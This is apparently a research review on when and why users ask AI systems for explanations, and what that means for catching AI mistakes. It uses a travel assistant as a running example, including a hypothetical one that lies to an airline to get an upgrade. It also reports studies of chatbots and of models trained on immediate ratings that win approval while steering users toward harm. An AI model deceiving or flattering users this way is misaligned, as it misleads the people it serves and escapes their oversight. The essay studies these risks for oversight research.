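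Many of the questions asked for something other than reasons. Almost a quarter were about repairing trust after something had gone wrong, such as whether anyone was hurt or whether the car had noted the other driver's licence number. Another 23% asked what the car could do or how it worked in general, and about 19% challenged its decisions. Participants also asked three or four follow-up questions for each main one. One person started by asking why the car had moved into the centre lane, and four questions later asked whether it could have moved right instead. The later question is more useful for oversight because the car might have rejected that alternative for a bad reason. The participant asked it only after learning that another vehicle had been close behind.

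The most informative count for a language-model assistant comes from Kim and colleagues. After each prepared response, their participants could either write a follow-up question or say they were satisfied. They wrote a question 56.6% of the time when their final answer differed from the assistant's, and 33.4% of the time when it was the same.

A user can disagree with an answer she expected, so disagreement is not quite the same as surprise. The experiment also includes a rough test of surprise itself. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, and their participants seem to have found the assistant's wrong answers more plausible than its right ones. If implausible answers prompt questions, the right answers should have prompted more of them. When the assistant gave an answer without an explanation or sources, participants wrote follow-ups to 71.4% of right answers and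 65.3% of wrong ones. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is small and was not among the statistically significant effects. Adding an explanation to a right answer had a far larger effect, cutting the rate from 71.4% to 28.2%.

Disagreement with the assistant made a follow-up question much more likely, but nearly two thirds of the questions came when participants agreed with it. Participants gave the same answer as the assistant about 76% of the time, so agreement followed by a question made up about 25% of all cases (0.76 × 33.4%), and disagreement followed by a question about 14% (0.24 × 56.6%). If participants always agreed with the assistant and still asked questions after 33.4% of agreements, the share of responses that drew a question would fall only from 39% to 33%.

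The remaining questions would be poor at catching mistakes, though. Participants who accepted the assistant's answer wrote a follow-up 33.4% of the time, whether the answer was right or wrong. Among those who rejected it, the rate was 67.5% for wrong answers and 46.5% for right ones. A designer who looked only at the total number of questions would see a modest decline and could miss that the lost questions were the ones asked more often after errors.

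Kim and colleagues also sorted 200 of the follow-ups by type. In 61% of them, participants wanted related information, such as the best time of year to dive at a sunken city. Another 17.5% asked for sources. Only 5.5% asked for an explanation of the answer, and 3.5% asked how the model had arrived at it. Since participants wrote follow-ups to 39% of responses, at most about 3.5% of responses led to a request for either kind of explanation. The researchers did not separate participants who agreed from those who disagreed, so disagreement may mostly prompt questions other than requests for explanation. Participants also knew they were in a study and never saw a reply, so these rates are a poor guide to how often people would ask in ordinary use.

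Effort may explain why disagreement mattered in Kim's study when unexpected results made so little difference in the XNLI experiment. XNLI participants only had to open an explanation, whereas Kim's had to write a question. When asking takes work, people may ask only when they doubt the answer.

### Knowing what to ask

Asking a question also takes skill. In *Show Me How* (2025), people used a chatbot that suggested changes they could make to get a more favorable prediction, such as a lower risk of heart disease. Users who knew something about the subject asked detailed follow-up questions. Novices rarely did, and often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with it. Novices have fewer expectations about the subject, so a bad suggestion is less likely to surprise them, and even if something seems odd, they may not know how to ask about it.

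Molaei and colleagues found that their car passengers often struggled to ask comprehensive questions about what they had seen. In a second experiment with 83 people, one group could only ask questions, while another first read an account of the incident and could then ask about it. The second group understood the car's decisions better. The first group had to work out what information they were missing before they could ask for it.

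One solution is to suggest questions to users. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a tool for explaining automatically generated plans. In a pilot study, users without expertise had trouble thinking of questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the tool less than its designers had intended. The designers therefore added a component that suggests questions.

Users do take up such suggestions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people judged loan applications with the help of an AI system and a chatbot that could explain its advice. They sent the chatbot 1,946 messages, about 32 each. This total may overstate their curiosity, because around 40% were based on five questions that the researchers had supplied, and others were greetings or requests for the chatbot's own opinion of the loan. Suggestions can also steer what people ask. If the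 traveller's assistant suggested "Why this flight?" after every booking, she might click on it often and learn each time that the 11:00 flight lands before her meeting.

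## Do bad outcomes prompt questions that good surprises do not?

Most of the surprises in these experiments were unwelcome, such as the robot leaving the cups behind or the cars crashing. People may therefore have wanted reasons because something had gone wrong rather than because it was unexpected.

The distinction matters for oversight because an action can please a user and still do harm. Suppose the traveller's assistant gets her an unexpected free upgrade by falsely telling the airline that she has a back injury. If surprise is enough to make people ask questions, she may well ask why she got it and discover the lie. If people ask only about bad outcomes, she will never learn what the assistant told the airline.

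*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) classifies outcomes by drawing on Judee Burgoon's research into how people react when others behave unexpectedly. An unexpected outcome is a *positive violation* if it is good and a *negative violation* if it is bad. An expected outcome, good or bad, is a *confirmation*. To measure whether bad surprises prompt more questions than good ones, researchers would have to compare positive and negative violations of about the same size and count how many people ask for an explanation after each.

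### Two, five or ten matches

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, used an invented dating site to test outcomes that were worse and better than expected. They told 227 single people in the United States that the site normally generates five "Top Picks" for each user. Participants then received two, five or ten, with a notice if the number was unusual. The researchers also varied how much explanation the site gave, from none to a detailed account, which made nine groups of about 25 people each.

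The paper's abstract and Penn State's press release, *To explain or not?*, both report that people who got the promised five needed little or no explanation, and that people who got two trusted the site more when it gave a detailed explanation. The two accounts differ about the people who got ten. According to the press release, a simple explanation was enough to raise their trust, but according to the abstract, detailed explanations raised it.

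The abstract is probably the better guide because it is part of the paper. It suggests that a surplus and a shortfall had much the same effect because both departed from the promised five. If the press release is right, whether the number was above or below five affected only how much detail people needed.

Neither account gives the number of people who asked for an explanation. Participants could request more information, according to the press release, but the reported results are about trust and how well people felt they understood the site. The researchers also decided in advance how much explanation each group would get, and an explanation can reassure someone who would never have asked for it.

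Ten matches may not have been a purely good surprise, either. S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests that people who get too many matches might think their dating criteria are too broad. The surplus was also further from the promised number than the shortfall was, with five matches too many compared with three too few. Still, lead author Yuan Sun says the team expected people to take a good result at face value but found that they were curious about it, which hints that a welcome surprise can make people want reasons.

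An earlier experiment described in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* hints that good surprises prompt fewer questions. People rated a partner that did unexpectedly well as more attractive to work with than any other, including humans. People can like a system and still question it, but someone this pleased may be slow to look for faults.

### A lower grade than expected

Ten years earlier, *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied violated expectations in a large online course, where learners had more to lose because their certification depended on their essay grades. Learners graded their own essays and one another's, and an algorithm adjusted the peer grades to account for harsh or unreliable graders.

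Kizilcec randomly gave 103 learners one of three amounts of information with their grade, then measured their trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6. A grade counted as lower than expected if it was more than two points below the one the learner had given themselves.

| Information shown | Trust, grade about as expected | Trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
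| The grade and how the adjustment works | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| All of that, plus the raw peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

A few sentences about the procedure closed the gap between disappointed learners and the rest, but adding the raw grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests the extra detail either confused people or drew their attention back to a result that looked unfair.

Learners got these explanations without asking, so the study has no data on requests. Kizilcec could not examine pleasant surprises, because too few learners got a better grade than they had given themselves. The study partly separates disappointment from the effect of a poor grade, because it counted learners who expected a poor grade and got one as having their expectations met. But learners set their own expectations, and people who overrate their essays may differ from others in ways that also affect trust.

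The explanation that worked is a little worrying because it would presumably have reassured learners just as well if their grade had been wrong. It cited a statistical procedure that had corrected their grade for bias, but gave them no way to check whether the grade was right.

### Robots that fail and robots that behave oddly

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, compared more kinds of trouble. They showed 186 people 16 videos of a robot dealing with people or objects. In four of them it simply succeeded, for example by fetching something or telling a joke. The other twelve covered six kinds of trouble, with two videos for each:

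- errors, such as throwing a box off a table while trying to grasp it
- inabilities, such as failing to reach a bag of crisps on a high shelf
- norm violations, such as driving between two people in conversation
- inefficient behaviour, such as making slow and unnecessary movements
- uncertainty about where something was or which way to go
- unforeseen circumstances, such as a door with an out-of-order sign.

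After each video, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the robot should respond in each of six ways: explain why it had acted as it did, apologize, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. Explaining why ranked first or second in every situation except when the robot had acted normally and succeeded. The other responses suited far fewer situations.

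Participants wanted explanations significantly more in some situations than in others. They seem to have wanted them less for rudeness than one might guess. In a follow-up study, *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave written descriptions of the videos to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Its ranking of when a robot should explain itself closely matched the human ranking, except that it ranked norm violations higher than people did.

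The inefficient robot is the most useful case for separating the effect of a bad outcome from the effect of a surprising one. It finished the job, and people still ranked an explanation among the two best responses, so people can want reasons even when the outcome isn't bad. But watching a slow robot is mildly unpleasant, and no video showed a robot doing better than expected. The ranking is also relative, so an explanation could come second with a low score if people rated most of the other responses even lower.

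*RFM-HRI* (2026) recorded people's reactions to a medical robot that failed at fetching items. Almost two thirds (63.9%) preferred the robot to be open with them in words, and the type of failure made no detectable difference to how they wanted it to recover. But as the robot kept failing, people went from uncertain to irritated. People come to expect a fault that keeps happening, and by then they may be more fed up than puzzled.

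### Advice that looks like a loss

*Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, by Tracy Jenkin and colleagues, comes closer to measuring behaviour because its experiment let people decide whether to ask for an explanation. In the experiment, 363 business students played hosts on a site like Airbnb. They knew similar homes had rented for between $110 and $170. Each student chose a price, and then a human or AI adviser recommended raising or lowering it. The student could ask the adviser to explain before settling on a final price.

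All the recommendations increased the revenue a student could expect, but advice to charge less still looks like a loss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a host asks $150 and has a 60% chance of finding a guest, so she can expect $90 on average. If she drops the price to $130 and her chance rises to 80%, she can expect $104. It is easy to see the $20 she gives up and overlook her better odds.

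Students were significantly less likely to accept advice that looked like a loss than advice that looked like a gain, although the difference was smaller when the adviser was an AI. According to Smith School of Business's *Explaining Away AI Insights*, only about half of the students asked for an explanation, and they asked the AI less often than the human. The experiment's design allows a comparison of good and bad surprises, but the article gives one combined figure for advice to raise the price and advice to lower it, which doesn't show which prompted more questions.

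Asking had little effect on what students did next. Many of those who asked kept their original price after getting an answer, even though following the advice would have earned them more.

Joseph Walther, one of the dating-site researchers, says that asking another person to account for surprising behaviour can be intrusive, whereas people seem unafraid to ask a machine. Jenkin's students, however, were less inclined to question an AI than a person. Jenkin and colleagues think people may consider an AI more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they could understand. The students were also more willing to take unwelcome advice from an AI, which is bad for oversight when they question it less.

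### Fixing and understanding

Whether an outcome is good or bad may affect what people ask more than whether they ask. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) studied how people judge the reasons an AI system gives for its actions. After a failure, people wanted information that would help them fix or reprogram the system, but after unexpected behaviour that did no damage, they wanted to understand the action and build a better mental model of the system.

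A person who wants to fix a problem has a reason to ask about it right away. The traveller on the 6:00 flight has to find out what went wrong before the seats on later flights are gone. If she gets an upgrade, she might be just as surprised, but her question can wait, and she may have forgotten it by the time she lands. The two surprises could therefore produce equal curiosity but quite different numbers of requests. This fits the weak link between curiosity and choice that Liquin and Lombrozo found, though no experiment here tests it directly.

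The emotions people recall from needing an explanation are mostly negative. In the survey by Deters and colleagues, 143 responses mentioned negative emotions, most often annoyance, and about 20 mentioned positive ones. Curiosity accounted for 15 of the positive mentions.

The annoyance could just as well come from not knowing what to do, so this does not prove that bad outcomes cause people to want explanations. Help with operating the software was by far the most common need, with 99 mentions, while 35 were about why the system behaved as it did. The survey also left out bad results that people dismissed. When participants described what the system had done to prompt the need, they mentioned unusual behaviour more often than outright errors.

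### How much valence adds

None of these four designs makes the whole comparison.

| Study | As expected | Worse than expected | Better than expected | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Five matches | Two matches | Ten matches | Trust and felt understanding |
| Kizilcec | Grade close to the learner's own | Lower grade | Too few cases | Trust |
| Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues | Ordinary success | Six kinds of trouble | Not included | Rated wish for an explanation |
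| Jenkin and colleagues | Not included | Advice to lower the price | Advice to raise the price | Requests and acceptance of the advice |

Wang and colleagues report that people wanted their kitchen robot to explain itself in surprising situations. None of these four studies has a comparable finding for whether the outcome was good or bad, regardless of surprise.

Bad outcomes may prompt questions for reasons beyond surprise. The review *When do past events require explanation?* (2017) reports that social psychologists have long held that negative events call for explanation more than positive ones. Explaining a bad result is also more useful, because it might help the person undo the damage or avoid it next time. But the robot that succeeded inefficiently and the daters who were curious about their ten matches are evidence against an added effect of bad outcomes. Kanazawa's attribution experiments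 also found that spontaneous thinking about causes depended on whether an outcome was expected, not on whether it was good or bad.

The best guess is that surprise is the main reason people wonder about an outcome, and that a bad outcome then makes them more likely to make the effort to ask. If so, the traveller would be curious about her upgrade but would ask fewer questions than she would about an equally surprising downgrade. Good evidence could easily overturn this guess.

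Researchers could get that evidence without much difficulty by having an assistant deliver upgrades and downgrades, warning half the participants beforehand, and counting who clicks on "why?" But they would need nearly 400 people with good outcomes and as many with bad ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the request rate from 50% to 40%. Only about 76 people received each of the dating site's three outcomes.

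Choosing suitable events would be easier because De Graaf and Malle have already had people rate robots' actions separately for how surprising and desirable they were. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues give examples from that work, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a big present, or giving tea to a man with high blood pressure who asked for a second cup of coffee.

### Failures that nobody notices

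In all four studies, the researchers showed people the bad result. The dating site even announced that it had found fewer matches than usual.

Some failures make little impression even when people watch them happen. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on a robot's performance, watched a video of it failing and then bet again. The failures included a slip (a sound plan badly carried out), a lapse (a forgotten step) and three mistakes (plans that were wrong to begin with), terms used in research on human error.

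The slip lowered the robot's perceived reliability by 3.40 points and the lapse by 2.46. One of the mistakes, involving a thermos, barely changed it (up 0.19). Nearly half of the people who saw the slip or the lapse gave that failure as a reason for betting against the robot, but only 5 of the 26 who saw the thermos mistake said it influenced their bet. The statistical evidence that the five failures differed is weak, but the pattern makes sense, because a robot that smoothly carries out the wrong plan can seem to be doing well, unlike one that drops something.

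The needless $240 ticket is a mistake of this kind, and it is harder to catch because the traveller doesn't see it happen. She isn't aware of a surprise or a loss, so it doesn't matter which is better at prompting questions.

To notice an error like this, a user needs information from somewhere other than the system's output. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people judged six job applicants using each applicant's CV and an AI system's suitability score. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Participants could see the mismatch because they had the CVs. They trusted the system less when its scores were wrong, and the researchers attributed this drop to violated expectations.

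Hunsicker and colleagues predicted that explanations would make a wrong score stand out, but participants who received explanations stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. All the wrong scores were too low, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a system scores a weak applicant too high.

People can think of questions about problems they can't see when they are asked to. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) had 100 people watch or read about robots doing housework, mostly without trouble, and write four questions after each scene. Questions about possible problems and how the robot would handle them made up only 6% of the 1,893 in the final collection, but participants rated them the most important for a robot to be able to answer. They rated why-questions second lowest.

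In another 43 questions, participants asked whether the robot had been careful about something. One asked whether it had tested the smoke alarm before cooking, a question people would not ask after a well-cooked meal.

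## Why do users skip explanations they could have?

Users often skip explanations that are one click away or already on the screen. They may agree with the system and see nothing to check, they may not want to spend the time, or they may prefer not to know the answer. Designers need to know which reason applies, because a shorter explanation might get a busy user to read it but not a user who suspects she won't like what it says.

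### Agreement

In the student-dropout experiment by Spillner and colleagues, 283 participants made a first choice about each of up to 15 students before seeing the AI system's suggestion. When the suggestion matched their first choice, they spent 54% as long on the final answer as when the two differed (95% confidence interval 48% to 62%).

The timings can't show how much less carefully people read explanations when they agree with a suggestion. A quarter of the participants saw suggestions without any explanation, and agreement shortened their decisions by about the same proportion as it did for those who saw explanations. So the time saved must include time that people would otherwise have spent reconsidering.

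Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in an explanation that supported the participant's own choice, and 87% of those tested missed it, which is more direct evidence about whether people read explanations. The researchers at first thought that almost nobody had taken the tasks seriously, but then found that fast participants did no worse than slow ones. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spent longer on hard cases. They concluded that their test had been "too well hidden" and that a glance at the suggestion was often enough to do the task.

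Their analysis was exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns in data they had collected to answer other questions. They also had no comparison group for the hidden instruction, so we don't know how many people would have missed it if they had disagreed with the suggestion.

Skipping the explanation usually does no harm when the user agrees with the suggestion, because two matching judgments are more likely to be right than one. The exception is when the user and the system make the same mistake. In this experiment, the AI system was wrong about four of the 15 students, and participants' first choices were wrong 34.5% of the time. If those errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 9% of cases (0.345 × 0.267), and about one agreement in six would be a shared mistake. Participants almost never corrected these mistakes. They changed their first choice in fewer than 1% of cases when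 the system agreed with it, and in 43% of cases when it disagreed.

People who agree with an AI system also save time by skipping its explanation, so it is hard to tell whether they lose interest or just want to finish. Two experiments in Hüholt's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), removed that saving by making everyone wait a minute and a half, whether or not they opened an explanation. Participants read about a self-driving car that could not avoid an accident and said what they would do. They then saw an AI system's decision and could click to read an explanation.

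In the second experiment, with 492 people, Hüholt adjusted the choice of scenarios as it ran so that about half of the participants agreed with the AI system. When the accident would damage only property, 91.3% of those who disagreed opened the explanation, compared with 78.8% of those who agreed. When it would kill or injure pedestrians, the figures were 87.4% and 84.9%. The effect of agreement looks smaller for pedestrians, but the difference in effect between the two kinds of accident was not statistically significant.

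So agreement can make people less interested in an explanation even when they lose no time by reading it. But around four in five of those who agreed still opened the explanation, which suggests that people who agree skip explanations mainly when they have something else to do.

Participants in both studies had to form an opinion before they saw the system's, a requirement also proposed as a remedy for relying too much on AI. In ordinary use, a person may see the suggestion before thinking about the question, find it reasonable and never discover that she would have chosen differently. This kind of agreement is probably more common outside the laboratory, and it gives her no more reason to read the explanation than if she had formed the same opinion first.

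### Cost

In *Passing the Buck to AI* (Mei, Pang and colleagues, 2025), 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. They could click to see ChatGPT's verdict, then click again to see its explanation. On average, they opened the verdict for 30% of the statements and the explanation for 23%.

Most of the skipping happened at the first click, when participants chose to answer without any help. Explanations therefore look unpopular in a count of all the statements, but people who opened a verdict also opened the explanation about three quarters of the time (23/30). Answering without help was often a good decision. When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, participants who looked at it answered correctly 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't look. The gap probably exaggerates the harm, since people are likely to seek help with the statements they know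 least about.

Mei and colleagues also measured *buckpassing*, the tendency to leave decisions to other people, on a scale from 0 to 12. Participants with high scores opened the verdict for 33% of statements, compared with 25% for those with low scores, though this relationship weakened once the researchers accounted for age, education and similar factors. Buckpassing made no detectable difference to whether people opened explanations, but each extra point was associated with spending 0.4 seconds less on an explanation. Each extra point on a similar scale for vigilance, the tendency to gather information carefully before deciding, was associated with spending 0.53 seconds more.

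The average time was 14 seconds, so a person who scored six points higher on buckpassing would spend about a sixth less time. The difference is small and would not show up in a log of clicks, but it affects people who like to hand over decisions, and they are the ones who most need to notice a bad explanation.

Users who weigh the effort of reading an explanation against its benefit can still misjudge the benefit. In the second of two experiments in the working paper *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) reports that participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate. Participants had to predict whether a borrower had repaid a loan, and could buy an explanation of an AI system's risk rating. Chan used a standard method that gives people no reason to misstate what the explanation is worth to them: they name the most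 they would pay, then buy at a randomly drawn price if it is no higher than that.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, an article about the paper, describes how this worked. The AI system rated a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate.

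This should have made the explanation more valuable. Before, participants would probably have assumed that the borrower had lost a job, so learning that the rating depended on the gap would have given them no reason to doubt it. Now the same answer would be a reason to distrust the rating, and any other answer would be a reason to take it seriously. But the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. Only when Chan took them through the reasoning did it rise, by 23.7%.

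Participants may have felt that they now knew more about the borrower and so had less need of an explanation. If users of other systems think this way, the people best placed to catch a mistake may see little point in asking. The assistant doesn't know that the traveller no longer likes early flights. Its reason for booking the 6:00 departure would be especially useful to her, because she would recognise at once that the old email was out of date. But she may not ask for it, because she feels she already knows her own preferences.

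Reading an explanation can also take attention away from checking the decision itself. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers, wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person reviewed six suggestions with a short reason under each, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without. The reasons were shown without anyone having to ask.

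| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions and any reasons (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decisions, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

Three participants never noticed the reasons. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking and mainly served to reassure people. That conclusion goes a little beyond their data. The plan's share of viewing time would fall even if people checked the plan just as thoroughly and then spent a few extra seconds reading the explanation, and the differences in absolute time were not reliable. The researchers also didn't report whether the accepted suggestions were good, so we can't tell whether any loss of checking mattered.

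Still, it is a good reason not to treat every skipped explanation as a failure of oversight. The traveller would find the needless $240 ticket sooner by checking her card statement than by reading why the 11:00 flight suited her schedule.

### Preferring not to know

People sometimes skip information because they are afraid of what they will learn. Hüholt's review of research on *information avoidance* lists three motives. The information may threaten what people believe about themselves or the world, oblige them to do something they don't want to do, or make them feel bad. For example, some patients decline the results of medical tests, and investors look at their portfolios less often when the market is down.

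The traveller whose assistant got her a free upgrade by lying to the airline could have all three motives. If she suspects something like this and asks, she could lose the seat, or keep it knowing how she got it.

Chan's main experiment created a similar conflict. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports that 2,512 people acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers who each wanted to borrow $10,000. The AI system estimated one borrower's risk of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow its recommendation about whom to fund, or override it and approve both loans. The loans were real, and each participant knew the lender would act on their answers if a random draw selected them.

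Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received a bonus only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper, gives the amounts as $0.50 and $1.00. Before deciding, participants could choose to see the risk prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of it. About 80% looked at the prediction, but only about 45% looked at the explanation.

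Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the prediction, but less willing to see the explanation. In a version that drew attention to checking the AI system for fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely than the others to avoid the explanation. Altiorem gives 8.8 points as the main estimate.

These participants could have been trying to save time, or thought a prediction was all they needed to earn the bonus. Chan's design makes it unlikely that these motives fully explain the behavior. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the plan registered before the experiment, called for showing some participants the borrowers' race and gender, and others whether each borrower's phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two pay groups almost vanished when these arbitrary details replaced race and gender. It also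 shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial. People in a hurry would have skipped those explanations too.

Participants also had reason to think that an explanation could cost them money. When an explanation revealed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Equal treatment meant approving a loan that would probably not be repaid. A participant who never opened the explanation could follow the recommendation without choosing between her bonus and her sense of fairness.

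This is good evidence that people sometimes avoid explanations to protect their own interests, but that motive accounts for only part of the skipping. More than half of the participants who could see an explanation declined, and the way Chan paid them changed that rate by nine or ten percentage points. Participants on fixed pay may also have avoided some awkward facts, which this comparison would miss. The amounts of money were also tiny. A loan officer might avoid explanations more if they earned a large commission, or less if they expected an audit.

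Skipping the explanation did not protect people from others' judgment. Chan let participants pay a small amount to cut the bonus of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced it. Skipping the explanation may still have protected people's opinion of themselves.

The Karlsruhe experiments found much less avoidance. Hüholt expected participants to be wary of explanations of life-and-death decisions, and participants did expect to feel more anxious or uncomfortable reading them. But they opened these explanations about as often as explanations of decisions about property: 85% compared with 88% in the first experiment, which had 393 participants, and 86% compared with 85% in the second.

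One result in the first experiment did look like avoidance. Among people who disagreed with the AI system, about 77% opened the explanation when lives were at stake, compared with 91% when only property was. But only 50 people disagreed about a life-and-death decision, and the pattern did not reappear in the second experiment.

Whether people opened the explanation was related to their motives. In the second experiment, Hüholt asked participants to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they had wanted to defend their original judgment and how much they had wanted an accurate understanding of the situation. Among people who disagreed with the AI system, each extra point of defensiveness multiplied the odds of opening the explanation by about 0.45. Among people who agreed, the figure was about 0.73, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Each extra point of wanting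 an accurate understanding multiplied the odds by about 3.2, but this is less informative than it seems because wanting to understand the situation is close to wanting the explanation.

Chan's participants probably avoided explanations more because they had more to lose. Hüholt's participants observed an imaginary accident, so nothing they read could cost them money or oblige them to act, and they risked only some discomfort. People seem to have little reason to skip an explanation that would only make them uncomfortable, and much more reason when the answer might make them give something up. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, the traveller is more likely to avoid asking about the upgrade than about a booking that merely makes her uneasy.

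### Why uptake differs so much between designs

The share of people who look at explanations varies by experiment, from nearly all to almost none. The table includes two experiments from earlier sections.

| Study | What users had to do | What they saved by skipping | How often they looked or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hüholt | Click once | No time | 85–88% of participants |
| XNLI | Open a panel | Some reading | 83–84% of results |
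| Chan | Choose to see it before deciding | Some reading, and perhaps an awkward fact | About 45% of participants |
| Mei and colleagues | Click for the verdict, then click again | About 14 seconds | 23% of statements |
| Kim and colleagues | Type a question | The effort of writing it | At most 3.5% of responses |

Some of this spread comes from what the researchers counted. Mei's 23% rises to about 77%, close to the top of the table, when counting only the verdicts that participants had opened. Kim's participants could ask about anything, whereas Hüholt's had a single button that could give them only one thing.

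Time and effort explain more of why users skip explanations. Hüholt's participants had to wait 90 seconds whether or not they read the explanation, and they had nothing else to do. Mei's participants could move straight on to the next statement. Kim's had to work out what they wanted to know and put it into words.

Repetition probably matters too. Each of Hüholt's participants saw one unfamiliar scenario and made one choice about an explanation. Hüholt lists this novelty as a limitation, along with uptake so high that there was little room to detect anything that might raise it. Mei's participants faced the choice ten times, and someone who uses an assistant at work might face it that often in a single morning.

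No experiment has varied all of these features together, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes. But the differences between designs are much larger than the effect of agreement within any one design. Agreement lowered uptake by at most 12.5 points in Hüholt's second experiment and the rate of follow-up questions by about 23 points in Kim's, while the highest and lowest rates in the table differ by more than 80 points. Because the rates depend so much on the design, only records of deployed products can show how often people ask in practice.

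Everyday use mostly resembles the conditions at the bottom of the table. The traveller has other work to do, her assistant makes many bookings, and she agrees with most of them. If 85% of people open an explanation when they have 90 seconds to fill and nothing else to do, she is probably much less likely to open one.

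## Would a system that anticipates its user stop being questioned?

The traveller might ask even fewer questions as her assistant gets better at guessing what she wants. *Preference anticipation* is a system's use of predictions about what its user wants, expects or would approve to choose its actions. It is mostly a good thing, since nobody wants to explain twice that she no longer likes early flights. But it could also remove the surprises that lead her to catch mistakes. The argument goes like this:

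1. Users ask for explanations mainly when something surprises them.
2. A system that anticipates its user's preferences surprises her less.
3. Some harmful actions don't surprise her.
4. So as the system improves, questions can fall faster than harm.

The worry is about *unquestioned harm*, meaning harmful actions that no user questions.

The claim that users ask mainly when surprised is too strong, since most follow-up questions in the experiment by Kim and colleagues came from people who agreed with the assistant. But the argument depends only on the weaker claim that surprise is what directs questions toward harmful actions. The experiment gives this some support, because only people who rejected an answer asked more often when it was wrong.

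A system that anticipates its users surprises them less, almost by definition. There are exceptions, such as the Facebook users who wondered how the site knew so much about them.

There is also evidence that some harm doesn't surprise people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. In about 50 cases, users adopted and acted on conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most still held the beliefs afterwards. In about 50 others, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted,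 and many regretted it immediately. These messages often damaged relationships, so the senders could see the harm. Harm can therefore seem fine at first and surprise users later, provided they see the consequences.

The same fault can also surprise users in one form and not in another. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, recall reports that Facebook asked people who had watched a video of an African man whether they wanted to see more videos about primates. The prompt exposed an offensive error. If Facebook had silently added a few more primate videos to viewers' feeds, hardly anyone would have asked why.

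### Expecting, approving and endorsing

A system can try to predict what its user expects it to do, what she would approve of after seeing the result, or what she would endorse if she knew all the relevant facts. These usually coincide, so they are easy to confuse. The example of the traveller's assistant shows how they can differ.

| What the assistant does | Looks as she expected | She approves on seeing it | She would endorse it if fully informed |
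|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her to the 11:00 flight for free | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gets her on the 11:00 flight with a needless $240 ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gets her an upgrade by lying to the airline | No | Yes | No |
| Books a 6:00 flight because a storm will ground the later ones | No | No | Yes |

An assistant that tried only to match her expectations would avoid the upgrade, but it would also avoid the 6:00 flight, which is the one she needs. An assistant that tried to win her approval would keep the upgrade and the lie. Either assistant could buy the needless ticket. Only an assistant that aimed at what she would endorse would get all four right, and that aim is the hardest of the three to learn because her reactions show only what she thinks of things she has seen.

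In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much approval can differ from endorsement. They trained a small language model to advise shoppers. One version learned from ratings of the advice alone, and another from ratings that also reflected the simulated outcome of the purchase. A different language model played the shopper and gave the ratings.

Then 200 people used one version or the other to choose among products whose features they couldn't see. On a five-point scale, they gave the version trained on immediate ratings an average of 3.74 and the other 3.69. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the advice again. The average for the version trained on immediate ratings dropped to 2.65, while the other stayed about the same at 3.71. The regret rates, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, were 64% for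 the version trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other.

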